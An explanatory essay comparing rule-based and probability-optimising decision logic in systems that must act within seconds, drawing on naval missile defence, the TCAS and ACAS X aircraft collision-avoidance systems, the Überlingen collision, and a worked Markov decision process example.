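# Rule-based and stochastic decision-making in autonomous systems that act faster than people can react, such as missile defence

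## What has to be decided in seconds, and what the terms mean

Some machines have to choose an action and carry it out before a person could take in the situation. Examples include the gun that is a warship's last defence against an incoming missile, the computer in an airliner that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and the automatic pull-up in a fighter that takes over the controls just before the aircraft would hit the ground. Designers have two broad ways of determining what such a machine will do. They can write the behaviour down in advance as explicit if-then conditions, which makes a rule-based system, or they can give a computer the probabilities of what may happen next and have it work out the best action. In civil aviation, the older collision avoidance system, TCAS, is rule-based, and its successor, ACAS X, works from probabilities.

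In missile defence, both firing wrongly and failing to fire can kill people, and much less information is public. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US military's joint missile defence command, said that future systems should identify a threat and select the interceptor themselves, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*.

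### The time budget

The shortage of time starts with the curve of the Earth. Some anti-ship missiles descend to within a few metres of the waves, where, as the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) puts it, they may escape detection until they are very close. A radar on a mast cannot detect what is still below its horizon. RF Essentials, a radar engineering site, gives the standard formula for the distance at which a target comes into view:

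distance = √(2 × R × k × radar height) + √(2 × R × k × target height)

Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and k is 4/3, a correction for the way air bends the beam slightly downwards. All heights are in kilometres. For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the two terms are 18.4 km and 9.2 km, which add up to a little under 28 km. A missile at 300 m/s, somewhat below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one at 850 m/s takes about 33. Raising the radar to 30 m moves the horizon out to 31.8 km, which adds only 14 seconds against the slow missile and 5 against the fast one.

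Those speeds are realistic. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, list Russia's Kalibr at the equivalent of 268 m/s and its Moskit at 1,029 m/s. The Moskit takes about four minutes to arrive from its full range of 250 km. If it flies in at 5 m, a ship relying on its own mast radar has 27 seconds of warning. Rough seas or jamming can shorten that, so the formula gives the maximum for a ship on its own. An aircraft or another ship in the right place can warn it earlier.

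Those seconds have to include the defence's reaction time, the delay between detecting a missile and launching something at it. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, work an example with a ten-second reaction, during which a missile at the speed of sound comes 3.43 km closer. At 850 m/s it would come 8.5 km closer. Ten seconds is of the right order for real equipment. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, collected public figures for 28 air defence systems and give 5 to 6 seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, 6 for the French Crotale, 4 to 6 for Russia's Pantsir and 10 to 12 for its larger Buk. Many of these numbers come from manufacturers and enthusiasts' sites, and they may not all be measured from the same moment.

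The best-known figures for how long a person has to decide come from the Red Sea, where US destroyers shot down anti-ship ballistic missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds". Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason gave the same range and said that the crew could see such a missile one to two minutes out. Rev's transcript, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, contains both remarks. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports that Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney put the whole process at nine to 20 seconds. In that time, he asked whether the missile was inbound, whether the ship's weapons could reach it, and whether anyone was out on deck.

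Officers recalled these times for reporters and did not measure them. The crews were trained and expecting an attack, and the missiles came from high altitude, where the horizon matters much less. The times can still be roughly compared with the time available to respond to a sea-skimming missile.

Suppose the ship fires an interceptor that averages 1,200 m/s, the speed that Jones and colleagues list for the US Navy's Standard Missile 2, ignoring the time it needs to accelerate. If it launches ten seconds after detection, it meets the 850 m/s missile about 11 km from the ship, 19 seconds after detection. If it misses, a second interceptor launched five seconds later can still meet the missile at about 4 km. If a human decision adds fifteen seconds to the original ten, the first intercept takes place less than 4 km from the ship, and there is no time for another. The same delay hardly matters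 against the 300 m/s missile, because the first intercept happens 16 km out, nearly 54 seconds before the missile would reach the ship. Whether an attack is "faster than people can react" therefore depends on the particular missile, ship and radar.

### From first echo to damage check

The military term for the whole sequence is the kill chain, or "detect-to-engage" sequence, as former US deputy secretary of defence Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*.

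Missile defence starts when a radar picks an echo out of the noise. A computer joins successive echoes into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Echoes are imprecise and sometimes false, so a track can give the wrong position for an object, or occasionally show an object that doesn't exist.

Identification is usually harder. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a query to an aircraft's transponder, and a valid reply identifies the aircraft as friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may still be friendly, because its transponder may be broken, so the crew or the software looks at other evidence, such as speed, height, heading and known air routes. The decision to engage comes next, followed by weapon assignment, which means choosing which interceptor to fire, from which launcher, and when. Finally, a person or the system has to assess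 whether the shot worked and whether to fire again.

Jones and colleagues split this chain more finely, into 17 steps, and gave each a level of automation from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the computer acts alone. They based each level on how likely an error was at that step and how much harm it would do. Collecting data, first detection and updating the track got a 10. Classifying the target got a 7, meaning that the computer does it and informs the operator. Choosing how to attack and checking whether friendly forces were too close each got a 3, meaning that the computer proposes and a person decides. With these levels, the chain took longer than the 9.7 minutes allowed in the project's middle scenario, and the team concluded that a defender would probably have to accept more risk.

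That result depends heavily on the assumed duration of each step, which the team did not measure. They took one threat that allowed about 59 minutes and another that allowed a minute and a half, and divided each total evenly over the 17 steps. This gave them 3.4 minutes for a fully manual step and about 5 seconds for a fully automatic one. Real steps vary far more in length. But whatever the durations, a slow step in a serial chain uses up time that every later step needs.

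### What existing systems leave to people

Close-in guns are the most automated. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun on US and many allied ships, "automatically detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and performs kill assessment", according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file. It also has a manual mode and override. Watts and Bode's catalogue gives distances for the automatic cycle. The search radar acquires the missile at 10 miles, and the software starts a track and assigns it a priority. At 5 miles, once the software has confirmed the threat, a second radar locks on for aiming. At about 2 miles the gun opens fire and continues until it has destroyed or disabled the target. Then it switches to the next threat or stops. For missiles that fly straight at the ship, these distances convert to the following times before impact, in seconds.

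| Missile speed | At the radar horizon | Phalanx acquires | Phalanx locks on | Phalanx fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 m/s (Kalibr) | 103 s | 60 s | 30 s | 12 s |
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 54 s | 27 s | 11 s |
| 850 m/s | 33 s | 19 s | 9 s | 4 s |
| 1,029 m/s (Moskit) | 27 s | 16 s | 8 s | 3 s |

The short times in the last column are the reason for the automatic mode. They are also why attackers like to have several missiles arrive together from different directions, since a gun that engages one target at a time has to divide those few seconds among all of them. The *60 Minutes* report describes a US destroyer using its close-in gun against a Houthi cruise missile a mile away, a distance that a missile flying at 300 m/s covers in roughly five seconds. The report does not say whether the gun was in automatic mode.

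With all such systems, outsiders cannot easily tell which mode a crew selected, so that last sentence about use may need a caveat.

 

Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry, that public sources give a fair idea of what such weapons in general could do on their own, but that outsiders cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike.

Ship-wide systems cover longer ranges and more targets. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) page, Aegis, which links the radar, computers and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers, is automated "from detection to kill" and can follow more than 100 targets. Work describes an automatic mode for raids large enough to overwhelm the operators, and adds that the crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

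*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes for Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the radar detects and classifies the object, people add outside information and apply the rules of engagement, and an operator can abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to approve each step.

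Hawley once asked an engineer at the contractor where the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, where misidentification is much more likely and the consequences of mistakes are worse.

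### People in the loop and on the loop

Patriot's two modes match two common terms in the subject. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can stop an action. A person on the loop may have very little control. Watts and Bode describe the Crotale operator's role as a veto with a time limit.

US policy requires neither arrangement, although many readers think it does. Instead, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition, but British doctrine, since withdrawn, called the same gun "automated".

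Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, define the terms differently. An automated function runs through a fixed sequence, while an autonomous one selects among programmed options based on sensor data. Neither term specifies whether the machine learns or reasons with probabilities.

### What "stochastic" can mean

"Stochastic" just means "involving chance", and chance can enter a decision at several places.

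Probability can be part of the system's model of the world. For a low, fast, inbound track with no IFF reply, a system might assign a 97 per cent probability to a missile, 2 per cent to a friendly aircraft and 1 per cent to a false echo. (The numbers are invented.) This set of probabilities over the possible true situations is called a belief state.

Chance can also be part of the computation. A Monte Carlo method draws many random examples and counts the results. To estimate whether a missile will hit the ship, for example, a computer can simulate a thousand slightly different flight paths and count how many hit it. Jones and colleagues used Monte Carlo runs to study how long their kill chain takes. Using randomness in the calculation need not make the weapon's behaviour random.

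The action itself can also be random. A policy specifies what a system does for each possible assessment of the situation. A randomised policy selects the action by chance, so the same assessment may lead to a shot on one occasion and none on the next. The main reason to randomise is to make the defence harder for an opponent to predict.

People often confuse using probabilities to model a situation with choosing actions at random. Suppose a system has the belief state above and a firing threshold of 95 per cent, meaning that it engages when the probability of "hostile" is higher than that. The system fires, and it would do so every time it had the same belief, even though its model uses probabilities. More elaborate planners can behave the same way. Engineers can describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities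 and rewards, then solve it months in advance and store the answers in a table. During the engagement, the computer only looks up the entry.

Repeatable software can still behave unpredictably in the field. Because of sensor noise, two nearly identical attacks can produce slightly different belief states, one at 94.9 per cent and one at 95.1. A deterministic system with a firing threshold of 95 per cent will hold fire in the first case and shoot in the second. Rule-based systems have the same problem near the cutoff for any numerical condition, such as a minimum speed.

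A learned policy can be deterministic or stochastic. It comes from training on data or simulation, usually with a good deal of random sampling, and designers often store it as a neural network. Once they freeze the network, it can return the same output for the same input every time, or it can assign a probability to each action and draw one according to those probabilities. The policy may contain no explicit model of chance.

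A single machine can also use both rules and probabilities. "Fire if the probability of a missile exceeds 95 per cent and the track is inbound" is an if-then rule that a person wrote, but it depends on an estimate. According to Work, US autonomous weapons do something close to this, using software that compares a possible target with a library of approved ones and does not attack if it finds no match.

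The choice between rules and stochastic methods therefore combines three questions that people can answer separately: whether the system represents its uncertainty, whether a person, an optimiser or a training process produced the mapping from situation to action, and whether anything random happens at the moment of action. For example, someone could want a system that models probabilities but chooses its action by a hand-written rule, with no randomness in the choice.

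### Two errors and no safe state

A defence system can go wrong by firing at something it should not hit (a false engagement) or by failing to fire at a real threat (a missed engagement). With the same sensors and the same time, lowering the firing threshold reduces missed engagements but increases false ones, and raising it does the reverse. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error would do, and a false engagement could do far more harm when an airliner is in the area.

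The two errors also make "failsafe" difficult here. In a failsafe design, a failure leaves the system in a state that does no serious harm. A railway signal that loses power, for example, drops to red, and trains stop. The nearest thing in US weapons policy is a 2012 requirement that a weapon unable to complete an engagement as its commander intended should "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input". The 2023 revision softened the wording on testing from "ensure" proper behaviour to "provide sufficient confidence" of it, as Paul Scharre points out in the annotated version from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

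Terminating the mission is a reasonable safe state for a weapon that searches for targets, since doing so usually just wastes a munition. A ship with a missile 20 seconds away has no comparable safe state, because holding fire may lose the ship and there may be no time to ask an operator.

There are four competing positions on how to handle this. Supporters of explicit rules want people to write and check the conditions for firing beforehand, because nobody will have time to think them through during an attack. Supporters of optimisation reply that sensor data is never certain, and that a computer that weighs how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be will make fewer disastrous errors than one that follows a list of conditions. Others favour runtime assurance, which lets a complex or learned decision-maker operate freely within fixed limits and uses a simple, checked monitor to override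 it when it nears one. Advocates of human judgement, including Bode and Watts, want international law to require that a person who understands the system and the situation can question and abort its use of force, and would accept that this rules out some weapons.

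## The case for explicit rules written in advance

People who favour explicit rules argue that the hard thinking should come before an attack, when there is more time for it. A ship's captain with fifteen seconds to decide can consider very little, but a week earlier the same captain could have studied charts of the local air routes and consulted a legal adviser.

In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) argue for writing rules in advance for Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system with interceptors in orbit. Such an interceptor can reach a missile only while the missile's engine is still burning, and only if its orbit has brought it close enough. In an attack with hundreds of missiles, several interceptors might be able to reach each one, and some apparent launches would be decoys or debris. The system would have to pair interceptors with missiles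 within seconds, too fast for a person to approve each shot. Golden Dome's programme manager has described automation that increases as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which shots the system should refuse to take. They regard these as questions of authority as much as engineering, and point out that nuclear command settled similar questions through doctrine and law.

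Proponents of explicit rules take Israel's Home Front Command, which warns the public of attacks, as their model. A radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds without human involvement, because people wrote the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches.

That is good evidence for rehearsal, but it applies only partly to weapons. Warning rules can be set to trigger easily because a false warning sends people to a shelter for nothing, whereas a false engagement can destroy an airliner. Nobody has thousands of real engagements from orbit to rehearse against, either. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the contracts awarded so far have bought interceptors and launches, but no rule connecting sensor to shooter and no model or test for such a rule.

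### Judgement before the fight

The idea is older than Golden Dome. *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, a 2009 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed writing the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire, as policies that a computer checks and enforces. People would step in only to override the computer.

Defenders of rules written in advance argue that such rules move human judgement to an earlier point rather than remove it. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Department of War to define human judgement across the whole engagement process and not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. On that view, an officer who decides where, when and against what a weapon may fire has exercised judgement, even if nobody presses a button during the attack.

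The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article, argues that a commander who allows an autonomous system to fire is as responsible for the consequences as if people had operated the interceptors. This works best if the commander could foresee roughly what the system would do, since someone can be answerable for a shot without having foreseen that the conditions would match a particular friendly aircraft. Supporters therefore consider it important that people can read the rules. A commander can review them before approving them, a crew can rehearse them, and an investigator can later identify the condition that produced the shot and the person who approved that condition.

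They also value a rule's repeatability, although a stored table of precomputed decisions is just as repeatable.

### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

Armed forces keep their firing logic secret, but the logic of TCAS is public and is a good example of a mature rule set.

TCAS sends queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and height. It can then give the pilots two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory tells them to look out for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells them how to change or limit their climb or descent. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the tests in its TCAS booklet. The main one estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

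time in seconds = distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

A similar calculation gives the time until the aircraft reach the same height. For a resolution advisory, the first of these times must be below a limit that depends on altitude. The second must be too, unless the aircraft are already within 600 to 800 ft of each other vertically. The limits are as follows.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
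|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |

Two airliners closing at 600 knots at 15,000 ft come one nautical mile closer every six seconds. They receive a traffic advisory when they are 7.5 nautical miles apart and a resolution advisory at 5.

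*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS then chooses a direction. The computer extends the other aircraft's path in a straight line and works out what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended, allowing the pilot five seconds to respond in each case. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point, unless that means crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the other direction gives enough separation without crossing.

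The computer chooses the strength of the manoeuvre last. In an example from Katz and colleagues, it has already chosen "down" and has four possible advisories: limit the climb to 500 ft per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 ft per minute, or descend at 2,500. It selects the weakest one that achieves 400 ft of vertical separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate over a data link so that they don't choose the same direction. The computers keep checking afterwards and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advice.

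A reader can check these numbers by hand. The FAA's model assumes the pilot waits five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 ft per minute, which takes about three more seconds. An airliner in level flight at 36,000 ft that gets its advisory 35 seconds ahead would move about 710 ft vertically, more than the TCAS target of 600 ft. If the pilot takes ten seconds to respond, the aircraft would move only about 585 ft, slightly too little.

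TCAS's rules work well on the whole. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft has it. The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but reduce the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system.

### What air-defence crews set beforehand

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US policy group, points out that when Phalanx, Aegis or Patriot fires automatically, it does so under defined conditions. People define those conditions in two stages. Engineers decide, often years ahead, which tests the software can apply. Commanders and crews then choose the operating mode and permissions for the situation they expect. Forces do not publish the values they set for these conditions.

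Commanders can set a weapons control status, a standing order on how freely crews may fire. In US usage, "weapons free" allows crews to engage anything they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits them to targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" allows them to fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. *Machines Under Command* proposes that commanders apply the same statuses to automatic systems. Under "free", an object would pass the identity test if the system had not identified it as friendly, while "tight" would require positive evidence that it was hostile.

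Under a hypothetical rule set, the system might engage any track that is heading for the ship, above a certain speed, inside a certain sector, and without a valid IFF reply. An airliner with a broken transponder would be too slow to meet the speed condition, but a fast friendly jet with the same fault could meet all four. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The commander can reduce the risk of friendly fire by keeping friendly aircraft out of the sector or by switching to "tight", which would lead to more missed engagements.

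Companies that sell more complex autonomous systems also want explicit rules to constrain them. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a deterministic layer that checks every action, whatever software proposed it, against the rules of engagement, human authorisation and geographical limits. The paper is a manufacturer's account of a design and contains no test results.

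The earlier of the two stages, design, gets less attention than it should. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and wants certification before the military awards a contract. Even a crew that chooses settings carefully can only choose among options that someone else designed, perhaps for a different war. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, inherited its logic from Safeguard.

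### Why small changes are hard to predict

The description of TCAS above leaves out most of the rules, including those that supplement the time-based test. If two aircraft are closing at only 60 knots, a 35-second limit produces no resolution advisory until they are less than 0.6 nautical miles apart, and a slight turn could then bring them together. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, 1.1 miles at airliner cruising heights, that triggers the advisory even in a slow approach. They also added separate filters for aircraft that pass well to one side and for those that climb fast but are about to level off.

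Each exception is sensible, but together they make the logic hard to follow. Michael Castle, an engineer who worked on ACAS X for the FAA, said that only a few people really understood the TCAS code (Rosenkrans, 2014, *ACAS X*). Changes that had seemed simple took much longer than the engineers wanted. More than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts came from aircraft that were safely and intentionally separated, but it proved difficult to reduce that number without losing protection. According to Katz and colleagues, this is because any change to the logic or its parameters can have far-reaching effects on both collision risk and alert rate that engineers find hard to predict. This is a serious problem for the argument from readability, because a person may understand every line of a rule set and still not know how the whole set will behave.

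Pilots also did not behave as the model assumed. Before TCAS entered service, analysis of radar data suggested that an aircraft would need to move less than 300 ft vertically in 90 per cent of cases. In practice pilots often climbed or descended much further, which disrupted air traffic control. They also ignored most advisories that told them to reverse a climb or descent. According to the FAA booklet, version 7.0 therefore began, in some encounters, with a milder instruction to limit vertical speed. But some pilots responded to the spoken form of such instructions, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", by climbing or descending faster.

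Version 7.1 corrected this and also changed the rules for reversing an advisory. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran more than eight million simulated encounters to evaluate it, partly to find out whether the new reversal rules, meant for cases in which one pilot ignores the advice, did any harm when both pilots followed it.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A mid-air collision made the need for that new reversal logic clear. Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were both at 36,000 ft on crossing paths over southern Germany. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes what happened.

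TCAS gave both crews a traffic advisory about 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the air traffic controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew began descending. After another seven seconds TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, according to the cockpit transcript in the BFU appendices, one crew member said "It says 'climb'", and another said the controller was "guiding us down". The Tupolev continued to descend, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890 ft.

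Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ran the recorded data through TCAS simulations and confirmed that the alerts had followed the rules. They also found that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. Supporters of rules count the ability to replay a decision like this among the benefits.

The weakness was in the rules for reversing an advisory. TCAS could do so only if several conditions held, including that the aircraft had already passed each other in height by more than 100 ft. Designers had included these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have reduced pilots' trust in the system. Because both aircraft were descending from almost the same height, they never met the conditions. TCAS instead told the Boeing to descend faster, and later told the Tupolev to climb faster. Engineers had devised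 a change to the reversal rules before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the changed version issued a reversal, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The standard containing the new rules appeared in 2008, six years after the crash.

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory. It did not list the reversal logic among the causes. Organisational failures lay behind the immediate causes. One controller was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger two minutes ahead could not get through. The written rules for crews also conflicted. The Tupolev's manual gave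 air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while international guidance left pilots free to use their own judgement.

The accident supports the objection that the designers based their rules on cooperation between the crews and left the system poorly equipped for a case in which one crew did the opposite. It would be wrong to go further and say that a faulty rule caused the collision. An automatic gun has no pilot to disobey it, but its rules still depend on assumptions about other people, including an enemy who will look for mistaken assumptions.

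### Fewer rules and narrower conditions

Supporters of rules can draw a different lesson from Überlingen. The crews had too many instructions, and these contradicted one another. BFU recommended replacing them with a single rule that pilots follow the TCAS advisory whatever air traffic control says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. TCAS version 7.1 simplified the advisories themselves by replacing several instructions to reduce vertical speed by different amounts with one, "Level off, level off". This sometimes calls for a stronger manoeuvre than the situation requires, but the designers accepted that because pilots would find the instruction harder to misunderstand.

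Using fewer conditions also makes it easier to check how they interact. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, which a team can go through one by one, but thirty can combine in more than a billion ways.

The other remedy is to restrict where the rules apply. TCAS gives no resolution advisories when an aircraft is below about 1,000 ft, and does not tell it to descend when it is below 1,100. Similarly, a ship could limit automatic fire to fast, low, inbound objects within a few miles, in a sector the commander has cleared of friendly aircraft. Such a rule would need few exceptions, but somebody would have to keep the sector clear, and an attacker could try to approach in a way the rule does not cover.

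Neither remedy helps much when sensor data is poor. TCAS bases its decisions on a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position, and it withholds the resolution advisory when that estimate is too uncertain. The pilots can still look out of the window or listen to the controller, but a ship that holds fire because of a poor track may not get another chance to shoot.

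## The case for optimising over probabilities

Supporters of optimisation think a system can do better than TCAS, which relies on one best estimate. Radar measurements contain errors, pilots respond late and missiles turn, whatever software the designers choose. Designers who write a rule that ignores this uncertainty are still making an assumption about it, usually that the most likely prediction will come true. Supporters would rather write the uncertainty down as probabilities, assign a cost to each bad outcome, and have a computer find the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability.

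Rule-based designs can allow for uncertainty only indirectly. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) explains that a system projecting straight-line paths has to enlarge the zone it protects, which causes more false alerts. A system that plans for the worst case also alerts too often, because it treats a very unlikely manoeuvre the same as a likely one. Engineers had adjusted TCAS by hand for so long that it contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost".

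They proposed that engineers should instead build models of the sensors, pilots and aircraft, and let a computer derive the logic. Recorded flights can show whether a model of pilots' response times is right, but it is much harder to say what evidence would settle whether a threshold should be 600 or 700 ft. An air-defence designer working this way would specify how missiles fly, how often friendly jets lose their transponders and how bad each kind of error would be, and the computer would calculate the conditions for firing.

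### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The usual model for such a calculation is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken. Designers can also write the rewards as costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

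"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, such as an instruction the pilot has already received, and anything the system can run out of. If the state includes the number of interceptors left, the calculation can account for the fact that a shot now leaves one fewer for later, which matters in the mass attacks that Gopalaswamy and Dant discuss.

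The mathematician Richard Bellman worked on such problems in the 1950s. Let J(s) be the expected cost from state s onwards if the system makes the best possible choice at every step. The Bellman equation is then:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and "min over a" means choosing the action with the smallest total. A policy that takes that action in every state is optimal.

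The equation defines J at each step in terms of J at the next. At the end of an encounter there is nothing left to decide, so J is just the cost of whatever has happened. One step earlier, the computer already has every number on the right-hand side, so it can calculate J there too. It then works backwards one step at a time until it reaches the present. This procedure is called dynamic programming.

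### An example in which waiting beats firing

Suppose a ship's radar shows a fast inbound track with no IFF reply. The ship can fire one interceptor, either now or after the next radar update, and after that it will be too late. The numbers in this example are invented. Of every 100 such tracks, 72 are missiles and 28 are friendly jets with broken transponders. Before the next update, 20 of the jets will turn away, while the other eight and all the missiles will keep coming. A shot fired now destroys a missile 90 per cent of the time, and a shot fired after the update does so 80 per cent of the time. A missile that gets through counts as a loss of 100, and so does firing at a friendly jet.

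The calculation starts with the last chance to fire. If the track is still inbound, it is one of the remaining 80, 72 of which are missiles, so the probability that it is a missile has risen to 90 per cent. Firing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 from a missile that survives the shot, plus 0.1 × 100 from shooting down a friendly jet, for a total of 28. Holding fire has an expected loss of 0.9 × 100, or 90, so the ship should fire. If the track has turned away, it is a jet, and the ship should hold fire, with no loss.

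Firing now has an expected loss of 0.72 × 0.1 × 100 plus 0.28 × 100, which is 35.2. If the ship waits, there is an 80 per cent chance of the inbound case, which has an expected loss of 28, and a 20 per cent chance of the harmless case, which has none. The expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 28, or 22.4, so the ship should wait.

| Time | Radar picture | Cost of firing | Cost of not firing yet | Best choice |
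|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last chance | Still inbound | 28 | 90 | Fire |
| Last chance | Turned away | 100 | 0 | Hold |
| Now | Inbound, no reply | 35.2 | 22.4 | Wait |

Over 100 such tracks, firing immediately would let about seven missiles through and send interceptors at 28 friendly jets. Waiting would let about 14 missiles through but send interceptors at only eight friendly jets. Given how these losses are weighted, waiting is better unless the later shot has less than about a 62 per cent chance of hitting.

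A simpler method that compared only firing now with never firing, which costs 72, would fire immediately. That would be a mistake, because the method ignores the decision the ship can still make at the next update. *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) found the same flaw in many cockpit warning systems, which evaluated each option as if the aircraft would stick to it until the end, even though the systems could change their advice a moment later. In the paper's example, an aircraft is approaching a mountain and may or may not be about to climb over it. If the pilot could still escape after the climbing and non-climbing paths separate, it makes sense to delay the warning until that point.

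### How ACAS X builds its table

ACAS X applies this method to aircraft. RTCA, a US body that sets aviation standards, accepted it as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

The version for airliners chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS. Its state has five variables: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose safe horizontal separation. The last variable condenses the horizontal motion, which vertical advice cannot change, into one number. This keeps the problem small enough to solve.

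The computer cannot treat every altitude separately, so the designers divide each variable into steps. The simplified 2010 version used steps of 100 ft for altitude difference and 250 ft per minute for vertical speed. That gave 21 values for each of four variables and 11 for the advisory, or 2.14 million states. A realistic version may need as many as 10 million, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012).

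The transition probabilities describe two things that nobody can predict exactly. The first is how the aircraft will move. The model gives them small random accelerations, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so they are most likely to keep flying straight but may deviate.

The pilot's response time is also uncertain. TCAS assumes a delay of exactly five seconds. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, describes a prototype that assumes the pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding immediately and, if they haven't yet responded, the same chance at every second after that. The average delay is still five seconds, but in about one case in six it is ten seconds or more. The prototype used the following costs:

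| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near-collision (within 100 ft vertically once horizontal separation is lost) | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each time step without an advisory | −0.000001 |

One near-collision therefore counts as much as 100 first advisories. Leaving later changes aside, alerting the pilots is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. The tiny negative cost in the last row rewards the system for not alerting, which encourages it to end an advisory once the danger has passed.

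The computer then works backwards from the moment when horizontal separation runs out. States in which the aircraft are at almost the same altitude get a penalty of 1, and the rest get 0. For each state one second earlier, the computer calculates the expected penalty of every possible advisory, stores those numbers, and uses the lowest as the state's value. It then repeats this for each earlier second. The possible paths through the states outnumber the particles in the universe, but the computer doesn't have to list them, because each state's value already accounts for everything that could follow. In 2012 the whole calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

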